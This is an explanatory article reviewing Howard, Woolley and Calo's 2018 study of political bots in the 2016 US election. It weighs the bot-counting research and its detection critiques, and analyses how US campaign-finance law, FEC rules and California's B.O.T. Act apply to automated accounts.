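# Howard, Woolley and Calo on regulating political bots

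## What did the article say about bots in the 2016 election, and how strong was its evidence?

A political bot is an automated social media account that posts about politics, or interacts with other users about it, with little or no human action behind each post. Campaigns, activists and governments have run such accounts since at least 2010, many of them on Twitter (now X), which had a fairly open policy on automation. Some identify themselves as bots, while others use invented names and pass for voters. Researchers use the term computational propaganda for the wider practice of using algorithms, automation and human curation to spread misleading political content on social media. Alarm about this practice grew around the 2016 US presidential election between Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, and raised the question of whether election law could apply to the people behind the accounts.

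Philip N. Howard, Samuel Woolley and Ryan Calo wrote *Algorithms, bots, and political communication in the US 2016 election* (2018). Howard was a sociologist at the Oxford Internet Institute. Woolley worked in the communication department of the University of Washington, where Calo taught law. They submitted the article to the *Journal of Information Technology & Politics* on 24 October 2016, two weeks before the vote, and revised it in July 2017. The journal published it in April 2018. In *Bots and Computational Propaganda*, Woolley later wrote that public alarm about political bots peaked in the spring of 2017, which was between the first draft and the revision. Because the article was written and revised over such a long period, some passages treat the campaign as still under way, others draw on the investigations that followed it, and one misdates a September 2016 debate to September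 2017.

### What a bot is and how one worked

Howard and colleagues define a bot as software that automates a user's interactions with online content or other people. A social bot is an account that uses such software to interact with other accounts, and a political bot is a social bot that does so about politics. They define a botnet as a network of machines that each run a program performing automated tasks. Often these are virus-infected private computers that someone uses to send spam or knock websites offline.

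The article's definition of a political bot varies slightly. Elsewhere it is an automated script "designed to influence public opinion", which adds a purpose that the account-based definition lacks. An account that automatically answers questions about polling places would meet the account-based definition but arguably not this one. Howard, Woolley and Calo concede that researchers use these terms inconsistently and that the confusion matters for election law. Gorwa and Guilbeault later built a typology to sort out the meanings in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*.

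To run a Twitter bot, a person wrote a script or copied one from a code-sharing site such as GitHub, then ran it on a server. The script connected to Twitter through its application programming interface (API), which lets programs exchange data and commands. Through the API, a script could do almost anything a person could do on the site and could read more data than the site displayed. A control system linked incoming data to the bot's actions. Its real-time part read other users' tweets and responded according to the operator's rules, while an offline part gathered information in bulk and queued material for later. For example, an operator could have the software watch for a hashtag and answer each post with a line from a stock of jokes, opinions and links. Customers who couldn't program could load content into commercial services such as Botize or MasterFollow, which delivered it on a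 schedule through existing bot accounts.

Howard and colleagues compare the better bots to "intelligent agents", software that observes its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal. Many of the bots they describe were cruder. These accounts had no photograph or biography, followed many people but had few followers, and posted the same message as their sister accounts at the same moment.

Howard, Woolley and Calo list many bots that were harmless or useful. News organisations used them to distribute breaking stories, and Wikipedia depended on them for routine work. Several bots tweeted when someone in a government edited a Wikipedia page. Members of the Black Lives Matter movement launched @staywokebot to draw attention to racial injustice and police misconduct, and journalists ran bots that criticised government surveillance. Any rule aimed at political bots in general would also cover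 these.

### Three uses in campaigns

The article focuses mainly on bots that simulate support, coordinate messages or ask voters for money and time. Its evidence for these uses is uneven.

The article best documents the use of bots to simulate support. Howard, Woolley and Calo open with Pepe Luis Lopez, Francisco Palma and Alberto Contreras, three fake Twitter followers of Trump who cheered his victory in the Nevada caucuses in early 2016. They judge that someone designed the tweets to impersonate Latino voters, but they could not tell who, and they cite no study for the case. They call the general technique "zombie electioneering", in which a campaign short of volunteers uses automated accounts to look as if it has a crowd.

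The article's older examples are better supported. In *Detecting and Tracking Political Abuse in Social Media* (2011), Ratkiewicz, Conover and colleagues described a system they built at Indiana University to track how links, hashtags and phrases spread on Twitter before the 2010 midterm elections. It detected an account named @PeaceKaren_25, which had posted more than 10,000 tweets in four months, nearly all supporting Republican candidates. A second account, @HopeMarie_25, wrote nothing original and retweeted everything @PeaceKaren_25 posted. The researchers also found about ten bots smearing Chris Coons, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Delaware, with thousands of tweets that linked to a website called freedomist.com. The bots added different hashtags to duplicate tweets and junk characters to the web addresses to keep Twitter from detecting the repetition, and they mentioned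 a few popular users who might pass the story on if it seemed to come from several people at once. The researchers traced most of these accounts to the person who ran the website.

Howard, Woolley and Calo's 2018 retelling is less precise than the original. They blame "a small number of conservative activists", misspell the candidate's name as "Koons", and present @PeaceKaren_25 and @HopeMarie_25 as bots staging public discussions. The Indiana researchers had described one account echoing the other and called the pair suspicious, but had not shown that software ran either account.

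As evidence of coordinated messaging, Howard, Woolley and Calo cite a newspaper report that networks of automated Twitter accounts and fake Facebook accounts spread stories about Clinton's supposed corruption in 2016, often in parallel with accounts belonging to the Russian government and to Trump supporters. They acknowledge that outsiders can hardly demonstrate coordination without help from the platforms. They had even less evidence of solicitation, having found no major political figure who admitted to soliciting people through bot services. The legal problems they raise about these two uses are therefore largely about what campaigns might do.

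### Counting the bots of 2016

The article gives no count of the bots active in the election. It relies on other research for its claim that automated accounts spread rumours, junk news and links to Russian outlets. That research includes a memo on Twitter users in Michigan, *Junk News and Bots during the U.S. Election* (Howard, Bolsover and colleagues, 2017). The article does not cite the best-known numbers, which come from two other projects.

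Howard and Woolley produced one set of data themselves, with Bence Kollanyi of Corvinus University. For *Bots and Automation over Twitter during the U.S. Election* (Kollanyi, Howard and Woolley, 2016), they collected tweets with selected hashtags from Twitter's free data feed, which supplied at most one percent of the platform's public traffic. They sorted the hashtags into pro-Trump, pro-Clinton and neutral, and counted an account as highly automated if it posted at least 50 times a day on those hashtags. That meant at least 450 tweets over the nine-day election sample, and 200 over the four days covered by their earlier memo, *Bots and Automation over Twitter during the Second U.S. Presidential Debate* (2016).

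| Sample (2016) | Share of tweets from highly automated accounts | Pro-Trump tweets per pro-Clinton tweet from those accounts |
|---|---|---|
| First debate, 26–29 September | 23.3% | 4.4 |
| Second debate, 9–12 October | 26.1% | 4.2 |
| Third debate, 19–22 October | 27.2% | 6.9 |
| Election, 1–9 November | 17.9% | 4.9 |

In the election sample, 4,160 accounts out of more than 3.7 million produced the 17.9 percent, a striking concentration whoever ran them. Kollanyi and colleagues report that the partisan gap widened from 4:1 at the first debate to 5:1 by election day, but the unrounded figures rise only from 4.4 to 4.9, with a peak and a fall in between. The memo's figures also imply that Trump hashtags led by about 2.6 to 1 among the less active accounts, so a good part of the 5:1 gap reflects the general tilt of Twitter conversation that week. The sorting was also rough, since tweets with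 the bare hashtag #Trump counted as pro-Trump even if they were critical of him.

*Bots and Automation over Twitter during the First U.S. Presidential Debate* (2016) attributes about a third of pro-Trump traffic and a fifth of pro-Clinton traffic to bots and highly automated accounts. The election memo identifies no operator, so the team's claim that the automation was "deliberate and strategic" is an inference from timing and hashtag use.

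The second project used machine learning. In *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion*, Bessi and Ferrara (2016) gathered 20.7 million tweets from nearly 2.8 million users between 16 September and 21 October. They ran the 50,000 most active accounts through BotOrNot, a tool later renamed Botometer, which compares more than a thousand features of an account with those of accounts already labelled as human or bot. They treated the 7,183 accounts that scored above 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, as likely bots. From these they estimated that some 400,000 bots, about 15 percent of all users in the sample, had written 3.8 million tweets, or 19 percent of the conversation.

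The extrapolation from 7,183 bots to 400,000 is the weak step. Bessi and Ferrara classified about 14 percent of the accounts they tested as bots, and their final estimate assumes nearly the same share among the 2.7 million accounts they did not test. But they list incessant posting as one sign of a bot, so there is reason to expect a smaller share of bots among people who tweeted only once or twice. Their figure for tweets by bots is more reliable, because the tested accounts wrote about 60 percent of all the tweets.

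Both projects found that automated accounts produced 18 or 19 percent of tweets, but they differ about a hundredfold on how many accounts were involved. The different weeks and hashtags sampled hardly explain such a gap. The methods were picking out different populations, and the similar percentages are probably a coincidence.

### How reliable was the detection?

The main weakness of the threshold, which Kollanyi and colleagues acknowledged, is that very active humans might reach 50 posts a day, especially by retweeting, and some bots might post too seldom to qualify. A committed partisan could manage 50 posts by hand by posting every nineteen minutes over sixteen waking hours. The top 20 accounts in their sample averaged more than 1,300 tweets a day, which is much harder to explain without software. A research review by the Social Science Research Council describes rules of thumb based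 on posting volume as contentious among researchers. The project also described its own memos as quick snapshots without peer review.

Botometer has drawn heavier criticism. In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) checked its scores daily for three months in 2019 on 4,134 accounts, including members of Congress, German legislators and self-declared bots. They calculated that in a population where 15 percent of accounts were bots, a strict cut-off of 0.76 would miss about 80 percent of the bots, and 41 percent of the accounts it flagged would be human.

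In a population of 100,000 accounts with 15,000 bots, those rates mean that the tool flags roughly 5,100 accounts, about 2,100 of which belong to people, and misses 12,000 bots. Because the tool can undercount bots even while flagging many people, false positives alone do not prove that researchers exaggerated the number of bots, but they do make a list of flagged accounts poor evidence about who the bots were or what they did. The scores were also unstable, with 27 percent of the self-declared bots in the main collection crossing the 0.76 line at least once during the three months.

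Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, went further and called the whole method circular. Their argument starts from the rule that any good classifier follows. Given an account's features *x*, the classifier should answer "bot" only if

p(Bot) × p(*x* | Bot) > (1 − p(Bot)) × p(*x* | Human).

The term p(Bot) is the share of bots in the population, which is what a prevalence study is meant to measure. Choosing a cut-off score amounts to assuming a value for p(Bot). When the scores of bots and humans overlap heavily, a researcher who expects many bots can pick a low cut-off and find many.

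In April 2018 Botometer scored 47 percent of the members of Congress on Twitter as bots at the usual 0.5 cut-off. A year later the figure was 0.4 percent, possibly because the tool's makers had added those accounts to its training data. When Gallwitz and Kreil repeated a German study of political parties' Twitter followers, the tool flagged 52 percent of them. They inspected 109 of the flagged accounts by hand and found no bots. More than a fifth had tweeted only once. They also checked a set of supposed bots from a study of vaccine tweets. Of the 121 accounts they could examine, 116 showed no automation and the other five were harmless.

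These criticisms apply only partly to the 2016 findings. Neither pair of critics rechecked the election data, and the tool changed between versions. Its tendency to flag dormant accounts would barely have affected Bessi and Ferrara's results, because they tested only the busiest users. The circularity problem does apply to their results, as does the risk of mistaking a keen human for a machine. But Gallwitz and Kreil overreach when they write that they have yet to see one credible example of a malicious social bot, since the network that attacked Coons in 2010 looks like one. Inspecting accounts that are still online also tends to miss those that a platform has already removed.

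The tool's makers have accepted part of the criticism. In *Social Bots*, Yang, Varol and colleagues (2023) explain that users commonly misread the score as a probability, when it was the fraction of the classifier's decision trees that classified the account as a bot. They acknowledge that accuracy falls on accounts unlike those in the training data, and point to methods that look for groups of accounts acting together. In *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), who include some of the same researchers, concede that biases, hyped results and misconceptions are widespread in the field. In the version published in 2025, Cresci and colleagues set out to refute fallacies on both sides, including the critics'.

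### Did the bots change any votes?

None of these counts measures persuasion. Howard and colleagues say that the impact of political bots is difficult to measure, and describe their role in American political conversation as "small but strategic". They consider the best-supported harm to be that bots attack and discredit journalists and political leaders, especially women, and they put less weight on changes in voters' opinions. They conclude that bots play an increasingly important role in "directing public sentiment", but the body of the article does not support this bolder claim.

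The available evidence on reach is mixed. Bessi and Ferrara found that people retweeted bots at about the same rate as they retweeted other people, though they rarely replied to them. But Ratkiewicz and colleagues found that few of the orchestrated campaigns they detected in 2010 had spread widely, and that many were failed attempts to start a cascade.

The most direct test concerns Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company that ran fake American personas. In a 2023 paper in *Nature Communications*, Eady and colleagues linked survey answers from roughly 1,500 American Twitter users to the posts that had probably appeared in their feeds. One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure to the agency's posts, and the most exposed were strong Republicans. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. This is good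 evidence against the idea that Russian tweets swung individual voters. But the study covers only one operation on one platform, and human staff ran many of the accounts. It also cannot rule out effects through journalists or the wider news agenda.

### After the canned message

The bots of 2016 mostly repeated what someone had written for them, so duplicate text was a useful sign of a bot. With language models, software can now write a fresh reply to each person, in character, for as long as the conversation lasts. In January 2026, Schroeder and colleagues warned in *Science* of AI "swarms", groups of automated personas that keep a consistent identity and memory, pursue a shared goal in varied words and adjust to the responses they get. Their article is a forecast with policy proposals, so it does not establish how common such swarms are.

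Independent measurement has become harder since X ended free access to its data in 2023. Yang and colleagues report that this led researchers to cancel or suspend many projects, including studies of social bots. Still, in 2023 Yang and Menczer described a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to write posts promoting suspicious websites. They found it because some accounts had mistakenly published the model's stock refusals, with phrases such as "as an AI language model". Their search would have missed a network whose operator filtered out those phrases.

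## Where did the article find that US election law fails to reach bots?

US law hardly regulates whether a politician's statements are true, and candidates need not meet the basic truth-in-advertising standards that apply to companies. Howard and colleagues therefore look mainly to campaign-finance law, which governs the money behind political messages. They find that its rules on coordination, solicitation and disclaimers are hard to apply to bots, and that most of what bots post falls outside federal regulation.

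### Contributions and expenditures

A voter who gives money to a candidate makes a contribution, while one who buys a television advertisement supporting that candidate makes an expenditure. Since *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court has allowed the government to limit contributions but not expenditures made independently of a candidate, because it holds that the First Amendment protects spending on political speech. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Court struck down a ban on independent spending by corporations but upheld disclosure rules.

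Regulation of such spending must serve a sufficiently important public interest, and Howard, Woolley and Calo explain that the Court has accepted only two. Informing voters about who pays for election messages can justify disclosure rules but nothing stronger. Preventing corruption, or the appearance of it, can justify limits on contributions. The Court defines corruption narrowly as a quid pro quo (money in exchange for official favours) and assumes that independent spending carries no such risk. Neither interest covers the distortion of public debate by fake crowds, the harm that most worries critics of bots.

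An exception covers supporters who work with the candidate. The law counts coordinated expenditures as contributions because someone who offers to buy whatever advertisement a candidate wants has in effect given the candidate the money. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this principle to online campaigning in *Campaign Legal Center and Catherine Hinckley Kelley v. Federal Election Commission* (2024). The court notes that the law capped contributions to any one candidate at $2,700 in the 2016 election cycle.

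### The internet exemption

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers these laws, applies many of its rules only to a "public communication". The term covers broadcasts, newspapers, billboards, mass mailings, telephone banks and other general political advertising. Under a 2006 rule, an internet message counted only if someone paid to place it on another person's website. Howard and colleagues conclude that bot posts are unlikely to be public communications, since Twitter charged nothing for a tweet.

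The 2006 rule narrowed a broader exclusion, though Howard, Woolley and Calo describe it as the moment when the FEC excluded most of the internet. According to the FEC's *Internet Communication Disclaimers and Definition of “Public Communication”* (2022), the agency had excluded all internet communications in 2002. A federal court rejected that approach in *Shays v. FEC* (2004), and the 2006 rule ended the exclusion for paid placements.

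Howard and colleagues also merge two separate exemptions when they write that the FEC excluded "uncompensated" internet communications from the public communication category. The FEC left free posts out of that category, and it separately exempted individuals' unpaid online work from counting as a contribution or expenditure. The difference matters for commercial bot vendors. They earn a fee, so the exemption for volunteers does not protect them, but their posts appear free of charge and so are still not public communications. The D.C. Circuit points out that, even under the 2006 rule, money a political committee spends on computers or salaries for online campaigning remains an expenditure.

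### Coordination

Howard, Woolley and Calo cite the legal scholar Richard Briffault, who judged that the line between coordinated and independent spending "essentially collapsed" in the 2012 elections. They argue that bots weaken it further, because accounts belonging to different groups can push the same message in concert without any visible agreement. They conclude that reforms of the coordination rules must account for bots, but they do not apply the FEC's existing test.

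That test, which the eCFR's *What is a “coordinated communication”?* sets out in full, has three parts:

- **Payment:** someone other than the candidate or party pays for the message.
- **Content:** the message is either a public communication of certain kinds or an "electioneering communication", a broadcast, cable or satellite advertisement that names a candidate shortly before an election.
- **Conduct:** the campaign requested the message, took a material part in decisions about it, or discussed it substantially with the payer. Hiring a vendor that worked for the campaign in the previous 120 days can also count, if the vendor uses or passes on inside information.

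Matching messages alone do not meet the conduct standard. This weakens the article's main example, in which bots, Russian government accounts and Trump supporters shared the same stories about Clinton. Most of the conduct standards also exclude information from publicly available sources, and bots make that exclusion easy to exploit. Without contacting a candidate, a group could program its accounts to repeat whatever hashtag the candidate posted. Howard and colleagues mention that Republican operatives and outside groups faced accusations of trading strategic information "in plain sight", but they do not connect the episode to this exclusion.

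### Solicitation

Federal rules define soliciting as asking or recommending, explicitly or implicitly, that another person make a contribution or provide anything of value. The restrictions depend on who is asking. Some political action committees (PACs), which raise and spend money on elections, may solicit only a restricted group, such as their own executives, shareholders and relatives. Others may solicit the general public but not foreign nationals, federal contractors or national banks. In some states, candidates for judge may not personally ask for money.

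Howard and colleagues write here only that bots can change their messages over time, which raises "difficult questions of legality and enforceability". Some of these questions are easy to imagine. A bot that answers everyone who uses a hashtag can't limit its appeals to shareholders or tell a foreigner from a citizen. If the software composes its own replies, its operator may not know that it asked for money. That could matter because the ban on soliciting foreign nationals applies to people who do so knowingly.

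But the internet exemption does not create a gap for soliciting contributions. The definition of soliciting does not depend on whether a message is a public communication, so an unlawful request stays unlawful when a bot makes it. The difficulty is noticing the request and proving who was behind it. The article's abstract wrongly refers to bots "illegally soliciting either contributions or votes", since anyone may ask people for their votes.

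### Disclaimers

A disclaimer tells the audience who paid for a message and, where required, whether a candidate authorised it. The FEC requires one on public communications that come from a political committee, expressly support or oppose a candidate, or solicit contributions. A political committee must also put disclaimers on its public websites and on any mailing of more than 500 substantially similar emails. Bot posts usually fit none of these descriptions. The bulk email rule, for example, does not cover tweets, however many near-identical ones a committee posts. Howard and colleagues conclude that the law requires no disclaimer on "most, if not all, communications made by bots".

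Howard, Woolley and Calo also explain why free posts are exempt. The Court accepts disclaimers as a way to tell voters about the sources of election spending, not the sources of speech, and a free post involves little spending on distribution. This reasoning doesn't account for money spent on production. A campaign must include a disclaimer when it airs a slick video on television, but not when it puts the same video on YouTube and has bots tweet the link. Voters therefore learn who paid to place a message online, but not who paid to make one that then spread for free. Astroturfing, the manufacture of apparent grassroots support, escapes the disclaimer rules in the same way.

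Political committees must still report any expenditure of more than $200 to the FEC, so a diligent journalist might find a payment to a bot vendor in a committee's filings. But a voter who sees one of the vendor's tweets has no name to look up.

### A worked example under the 2018 rules

Suppose a political committee spends $500,000 to help Smith, a Senate candidate, in the last month of the campaign. It pays $380,000 for a video urging people to vote for Smith, $80,000 to a vendor that controls 2,000 automated accounts, and $40,000 for a poll showing which voters to target. Each account posts a link to the video ten times a day for 30 days, for a total of 600,000 posts. The committee pays the platform nothing. Smith's staff asked for the poll, and every morning they send the vendor a private message naming a hashtag and an audience.

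The committee pays for the messages, and the morning instructions easily meet the conduct standard. But nobody paid to place the posts on the platform, so they fail the content standard. They are not coordinated communications, however closely Smith's staff direct them, and for the same reason they need no disclaimers. If the committee had spent the $500,000 on a television campaign under Smith's direction, the full amount would have been a contribution, $497,300 over the $2,700 limit.

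A separate rule treats other coordinated spending as a contribution, but in 2018 the FEC had not settled how it applied to money spent preparing posts that were free to put online. The question arose over Correct the Record, a political committee that supported Clinton and relied on the internet exemption to work openly with her 2016 campaign. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the FEC that the committee had spent close to $6 million in this way. The committee had announced that more than $1 million would go to a "digital task force" of paid staff who would take on Clinton's critics online.

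The FEC's lawyers recommended finding reason to believe that the committee and the campaign had broken the law. The four sitting commissioners split two to two, and the agency dismissed the complaint. The two who voted against proceeding reasoned that the exemption covered all the "input costs" of a free post, including polls, consultants and a paid blogger's salary, which would mean that Smith has received no contribution.

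### The same network today

The FEC has changed its definition of a public communication twice since the article appeared. The 2022 rule, in force since March 2023, added apps, digital devices and advertising platforms to websites, but still covered only messages that someone pays to place. The FEC did not adopt two broader ideas. One commenter had urged it to require a disclaimer whenever content cost money to produce, even if its owner posted it for free. A draft the agency published in 2019 would have covered messages "produced for a fee" and later shares of them, and so would have covered Smith's video.

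The FEC's *Technological Modernization* (2024) then added messages "promoted for a fee" to the definition of public communication, effective March 2024. The eCFR's current *Public communication* defines this as paying the website or platform itself to increase a message's circulation there. Axios' *FEC signals it will not regulate political social media influencers* (2023) reported that influencers paid to post on their own accounts would face no new requirements unless someone also paid the platform to boost the posts. The same seems to apply to a vendor that posts from its own bot accounts.

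Smith's 600,000 posts therefore still need no disclaimers and don't meet the content standard. But if the committee paid the platform $1,000 to promote one of them, that post would need a disclaimer and count as a coordinated communication. Some or all of the video's cost might count too, because even the two commissioners who favored a broad reading of the exemption accepted that input costs count when the online message is itself a contribution.

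The law on coordinated spending has changed more. In July 2024 the D.C. Circuit held that the FEC had acted contrary to law in dismissing the complaint about Correct the Record. The court ruled that the exemption cannot cover spending only tangentially related to an eventual post. Its main example was a poll whose results later appeared online.

| Cost in the example | Two commissioners' reading | Likely position since the 2024 ruling |
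|---|---|---|
| Video, $380,000 | Exempt | Exempt |
| Bot vendor, $80,000 | Exempt | Unsettled |
| Poll, $40,000 | Exempt | Contribution |

The video probably remains exempt because the Campaign Legal Center itself accepted that the exemption covers some production costs, including those of videos for free online posting. The gap that Howard and colleagues identified therefore remains, even though the watchdog won its lawsuit. The vendor's fee is harder to classify because it pays directly for free posts, which favours an exemption, but the FEC treats committee salaries as expenditures, which weighs against one. If only the poll counts, Smith has still received $40,000, which is $37,300 over the 2018 limit.

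The answer would differ if Smith's own party paid, because a party may now fund a bot network on a candidate's instructions without any limit. The FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) explains that on 30 June 2026, in *NRSC v. FEC*, the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their candidates. The vote was 6–3, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court opens floodgates to more coordinated campaign spending*. The Court noted that the limit on a national party's coordinated spending had ranged from $130,600 to $4,071,800 for a Senate candidate and had been at most $130,600 for a House candidate.

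Other groups do not have that freedom. According to the law firm Covington's analysis, *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), the ruling leaves in place the limits on what individuals and corporate PACs may contribute. The Court also reaffirmed that preventing quid pro quo corruption, or its appearance, is the only ground for restricting campaign money. It relied partly on disclosure to stop donors from evading the remaining limits, but for free bot posts, disclosure extends only to the committee's filings.

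Enforcement has meanwhile stalled. The FEC needs the votes of four of its six commissioners to open an investigation, but on 7 December 2026 it had only two commissioners (Greenwood 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*). It had lacked a quorum for 19 months and had a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters, about a third of them close to the five-year deadline for seeking civil penalties. The Senate was due to vote that evening on two nominees who would restore the quorum. Even with four commissioners, the agency could deadlock again, as it did over Correct the Record. In that case, nearly eight years passed between the complaint and the appeals court's ruling.

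### Weak points in the legal argument

Howard and colleagues claim more in the article's abstract than they support in its body. In the abstract, they say they demonstrate that bots are likely to interfere with political communication by "violating rules on disclosure", among other ways. In the body, they find that the disclaimer rules do not apply to most bot posts, so those posts can't violate them. They may mean that bots defeat the purpose of disclosure. That is a reasonable but different complaint, and it calls for a new rule rather than enforcement of existing ones. Their more cautious statement, that bots add uncertainty to "already murky domains", fits their evidence better.

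Howard, Woolley and Calo also say little about how the law differs between operators. A volunteer who runs a bot from home without pay is exempt by design, because the FEC wanted to leave individual citizens free to discuss elections online. A committee that pays a vendor $80,000 has a much weaker claim to that exemption. Treating both cases as one gap makes the volunteer's exemption look like an oversight.

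The article's largest legal error is its claim that coordination on automated political communication becomes a matter of "treason" if it involves candidates and foreign governments. The Constitution defines treason much more narrowly, as levying war against the United States or "adhering to their Enemies, giving them Aid and Comfort". Courts and scholars generally take "enemies" to mean countries in open hostilities with the United States, and Russia was not one in 2016. A candidate who shared a bot network with a friendly government would be even further from the definition.

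Federal election law already had a more suitable prohibition. It bars foreign nationals, including foreign governments, from making contributions or expenditures in connection with any US election, and bars Americans from soliciting or accepting such contributions. The expenditure ban applies whether or not a message is a public communication, so a foreign government that pays for a bot network to support a candidate may break the law even if none of the posts needs a disclaimer. Prosecutors also had an alternative to treason charges. In February 2018, two months before the article appeared, Special Counsel Robert Mueller charged Russia's Internet Research Agency with conspiracy to defraud the United States, partly by obstructing the FEC's work.

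## What remedies did the authors propose, and what do bot disclosure laws require?

Howard, Woolley and Calo do not draft a bot disclosure rule in their 2018 article. They come closest to a proposal in their discussion of coordination, where they write that any reform of the law must take account of bots, but they do not say what such a reform would contain. Howard and Woolley made more specific proposals elsewhere, and Calo later criticised the laws that legislators wrote.

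### Red flags and data rules

Woolley and Howard (2016) had already called for labels in *Bots Unite to Automate the Presidential Election*, an essay for *Wired*. They wanted social media sites to identify fake users clearly, for example with "big red flags". They asked candidates to police their own accounts and pledge to fight computational propaganda. They also criticized the FEC, which had issued very few advisory statements on campaigns' use of social media and, as far as they could see, had not begun to think about bots. They did not want anyone to block speech. The 2018 article reuses the essay's opening about Trump's three fake Latino supporters but leaves out these proposals.

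Woolley and Howard argued that the labels were feasible because Facebook and Twitter could already mark messages that came from a mobile phone or through an API. A label based on how a post reached the site would not require the platform to guess whether a person wrote it, but it would also mark news feeds and posts that people had written and scheduled. A label based on an account's behaviour would have the problem Rauchfleisch and Kaiser found with Botometer, which flagged many humans as bots.

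In 2018 Howard had an opportunity to repeat the demand for labels. After a hearing of the Senate Intelligence Committee on 1 August, Senator King asked witnesses for recommendations on several topics, including requirements to label bot activity. Howard (2018), in *Questions for the Record*, answered in September with five reforms that concern data instead:

- Technology firms would have to tell users, on request, which advertisers, data miners and political consultants had used information about them.
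- Platforms would have to let users donate their data to civic groups, political parties or medical researchers of their choice.
- Platforms would reserve 10 percent of their advertisements for public service announcements and pass 10 percent of user data to public health researchers, journalists, educators and similar groups.
- Governments would extend existing bans on profiting from certain public data, such as voter registration records, to more of the socially valuable data that companies hold.
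- Public agencies would regularly audit social media algorithms, and platforms would archive all advertisements for possible use by investigators.

Howard objected that government regulation of content would create "massive new censorship mechanisms". This objection applies less to labels, because a platform can mark an account as automated without judging its messages. Laursen's *How Bots Win Friends and Influence People* had already reported Howard's doubts about regulation. Howard was pessimistic about whether rules could keep up with bots. The team's working paper called on social media firms to redesign their platforms to promote democracy.

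Howard also told Senator Manchin that users should be able to see which organisations had paid to advertise to them. This would do little about bots that post for free. The committee in the earlier example, which hires a bot vendor to help Smith, pays the platform nothing, so it would not be listed. Howard's first reform might expose the committee to voters who asked, if it had used the platform's data to choose its targets.

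Woolley's later recommendations are broader. In the chapter on computational propaganda, Woolley calls for more research on how such propaganda breaks existing laws, and for better detection tools for journalists and activists. Woolley thinks software can solve only part of the problem and must be accompanied by "social solutions." In *Digital disinformation is destroying society but we can fight back*, *The Economist* presented Woolley's book *The Reality Game* with the argument that new laws can improve the integrity of online information. According to the *Texas Observer*, the book also argues that breaking up the technology giants won't be enough. These positions concern the technology industry as a whole and don't specify what a law on bots should require.

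### Disclaimers and bot labels

Bot disclosure laws require only a notice that an account is automated. The notice need not identify who runs the account or pays for it, whereas the FEC's disclaimer rules require naming the payer. The two notices would fill different parts of the gaps that Howard, Woolley and Calo identified.

| Gap | What a disclaimer would add | What a bot disclosure would add |
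|---|---|---|
| Expensive content spread through free posts | Who paid for it | Only that software posted it |
| Astroturfing | Who paid for the apparent support | That the supporters are not people |
| Hidden coordination | Whether the candidate authorised the message | Nothing about the candidate |
| Solicitation by bots | Who is asking for money | That software is asking |

Suppose one of the 2,000 accounts in the Smith example has a woman's name and photograph. If the account carried only a disclaimer, a voter would learn that a committee paid for the account's posts but might think the woman was a real supporter. A voter who saw only a bot disclosure would learn that she does not exist, but not that a committee had spent $500,000 on the operation. Neither notice would make an unlawful solicitation lawful or prove what Smith's staff told the vendor.

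### What California's B.O.T. Act prohibits

California passed the first US law on bots five months after the article appeared. Governor Jerry Brown signed the Bolstering Online Transparency Act, or B.O.T. Act, on 28 September 2018, and it took effect on 1 July 2019. Its operative text, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), is a few sentences long.

Under the act, an online account is a bot if it is automated and "all or substantially all" of what it does or posts is "not the result of a person". Read literally, this could exclude every bot, since a person wrote or launched the software. The sensible reading is that no person directly performs most of the actions. *I Smell a Bot*, a comment in the *Houston Law Review*, notes that the definition leaves room for some human control. But an operator who writes a third of an account's posts could argue that the account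 is not a bot. The definition would also exclude the paid staff who posted for Correct the Record and the employees of Russia's Internet Research Agency when they wrote their own posts.

The ban applies to any person who uses a bot to "communicate or interact" online with someone in California. "Person" includes companies, associations and governments. The act does not make programmers liable merely for creating a bot that someone else misuses. A bot need only interact with someone to come under the law. *I Smell a Bot* gives the example of a Facebook friend request, but leaves open whether a court would treat one as speech.

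To violate the law, a bot's user must intend to mislead the other person about the bot's artificial identity, and must do so "for the purpose of knowingly deceiving the person about the content of the communication". It may therefore be lawful for a bot to pose as a voter and post an accurate quotation from a candidate, because it deceives people only about who is speaking. A prosecutor could reply that the content is also false when a bot says "I'm a nurse and I'm voting for Smith". That argument is harder to make about an account that only posts a link to a truthful video.

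The law firm Cooley considers the intent requirement easier to meet than it looks. Its lawyers suggest a prosecutor might need to show little more than that a company knowingly used a human-seeming bot without disclosing that it was a bot. This would be good evidence of an intent to mislead people about the bot's identity, but it would not establish an intent to deceive them about the content, which the act also requires.

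The deception must also aim to encourage a commercial purchase or sale, or to influence "a vote in an election". Cooley reads the election clause broadly enough to cover posts on divisive social issues, as well as direct appeals for a candidate. But the act does not cover astroturf lobbying, one of the uses that Howard and colleagues describe, because a bot that fakes support for a bill in the legislature is not trying to influence an election. A request for a campaign donation is not obviously a commercial sale, although a prosecutor could argue that the donation was meant to influence the vote.

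A user who states that the account is a bot is not liable under the act, provided that the notice is clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot contacts. The act therefore bans certain deceptive uses of bots but does not require every bot to carry a label. Disclosure does not excuse fraud, because other laws continue to apply.

The act's ban covers any public-facing website or app, so a deceptive bot on a small local forum can violate it. The threshold of 10 million monthly US visitors or users applies only to the act's definition of an "online platform", a term used only to state that the act imposes no duty on such platforms' service providers. Large platforms need not find, label or remove bots, because legislators cut a takedown clause from the bill.

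### Penalties and enforcement

The B.O.T. Act sets no penalty and does not designate anyone to enforce it. ABTL (2019), an association of business trial lawyers, pointed out that the act does not specify whether a person misled by a bot can sue, or for what.

Cooley argues that public prosecutors can use California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs might try to use the same law. If a court counted each of the 600,000 posts in the Smith example as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $1.5 billion. But many of the posts would never reach a Californian, and a court might treat each account or campaign, rather than each post, as a violation.

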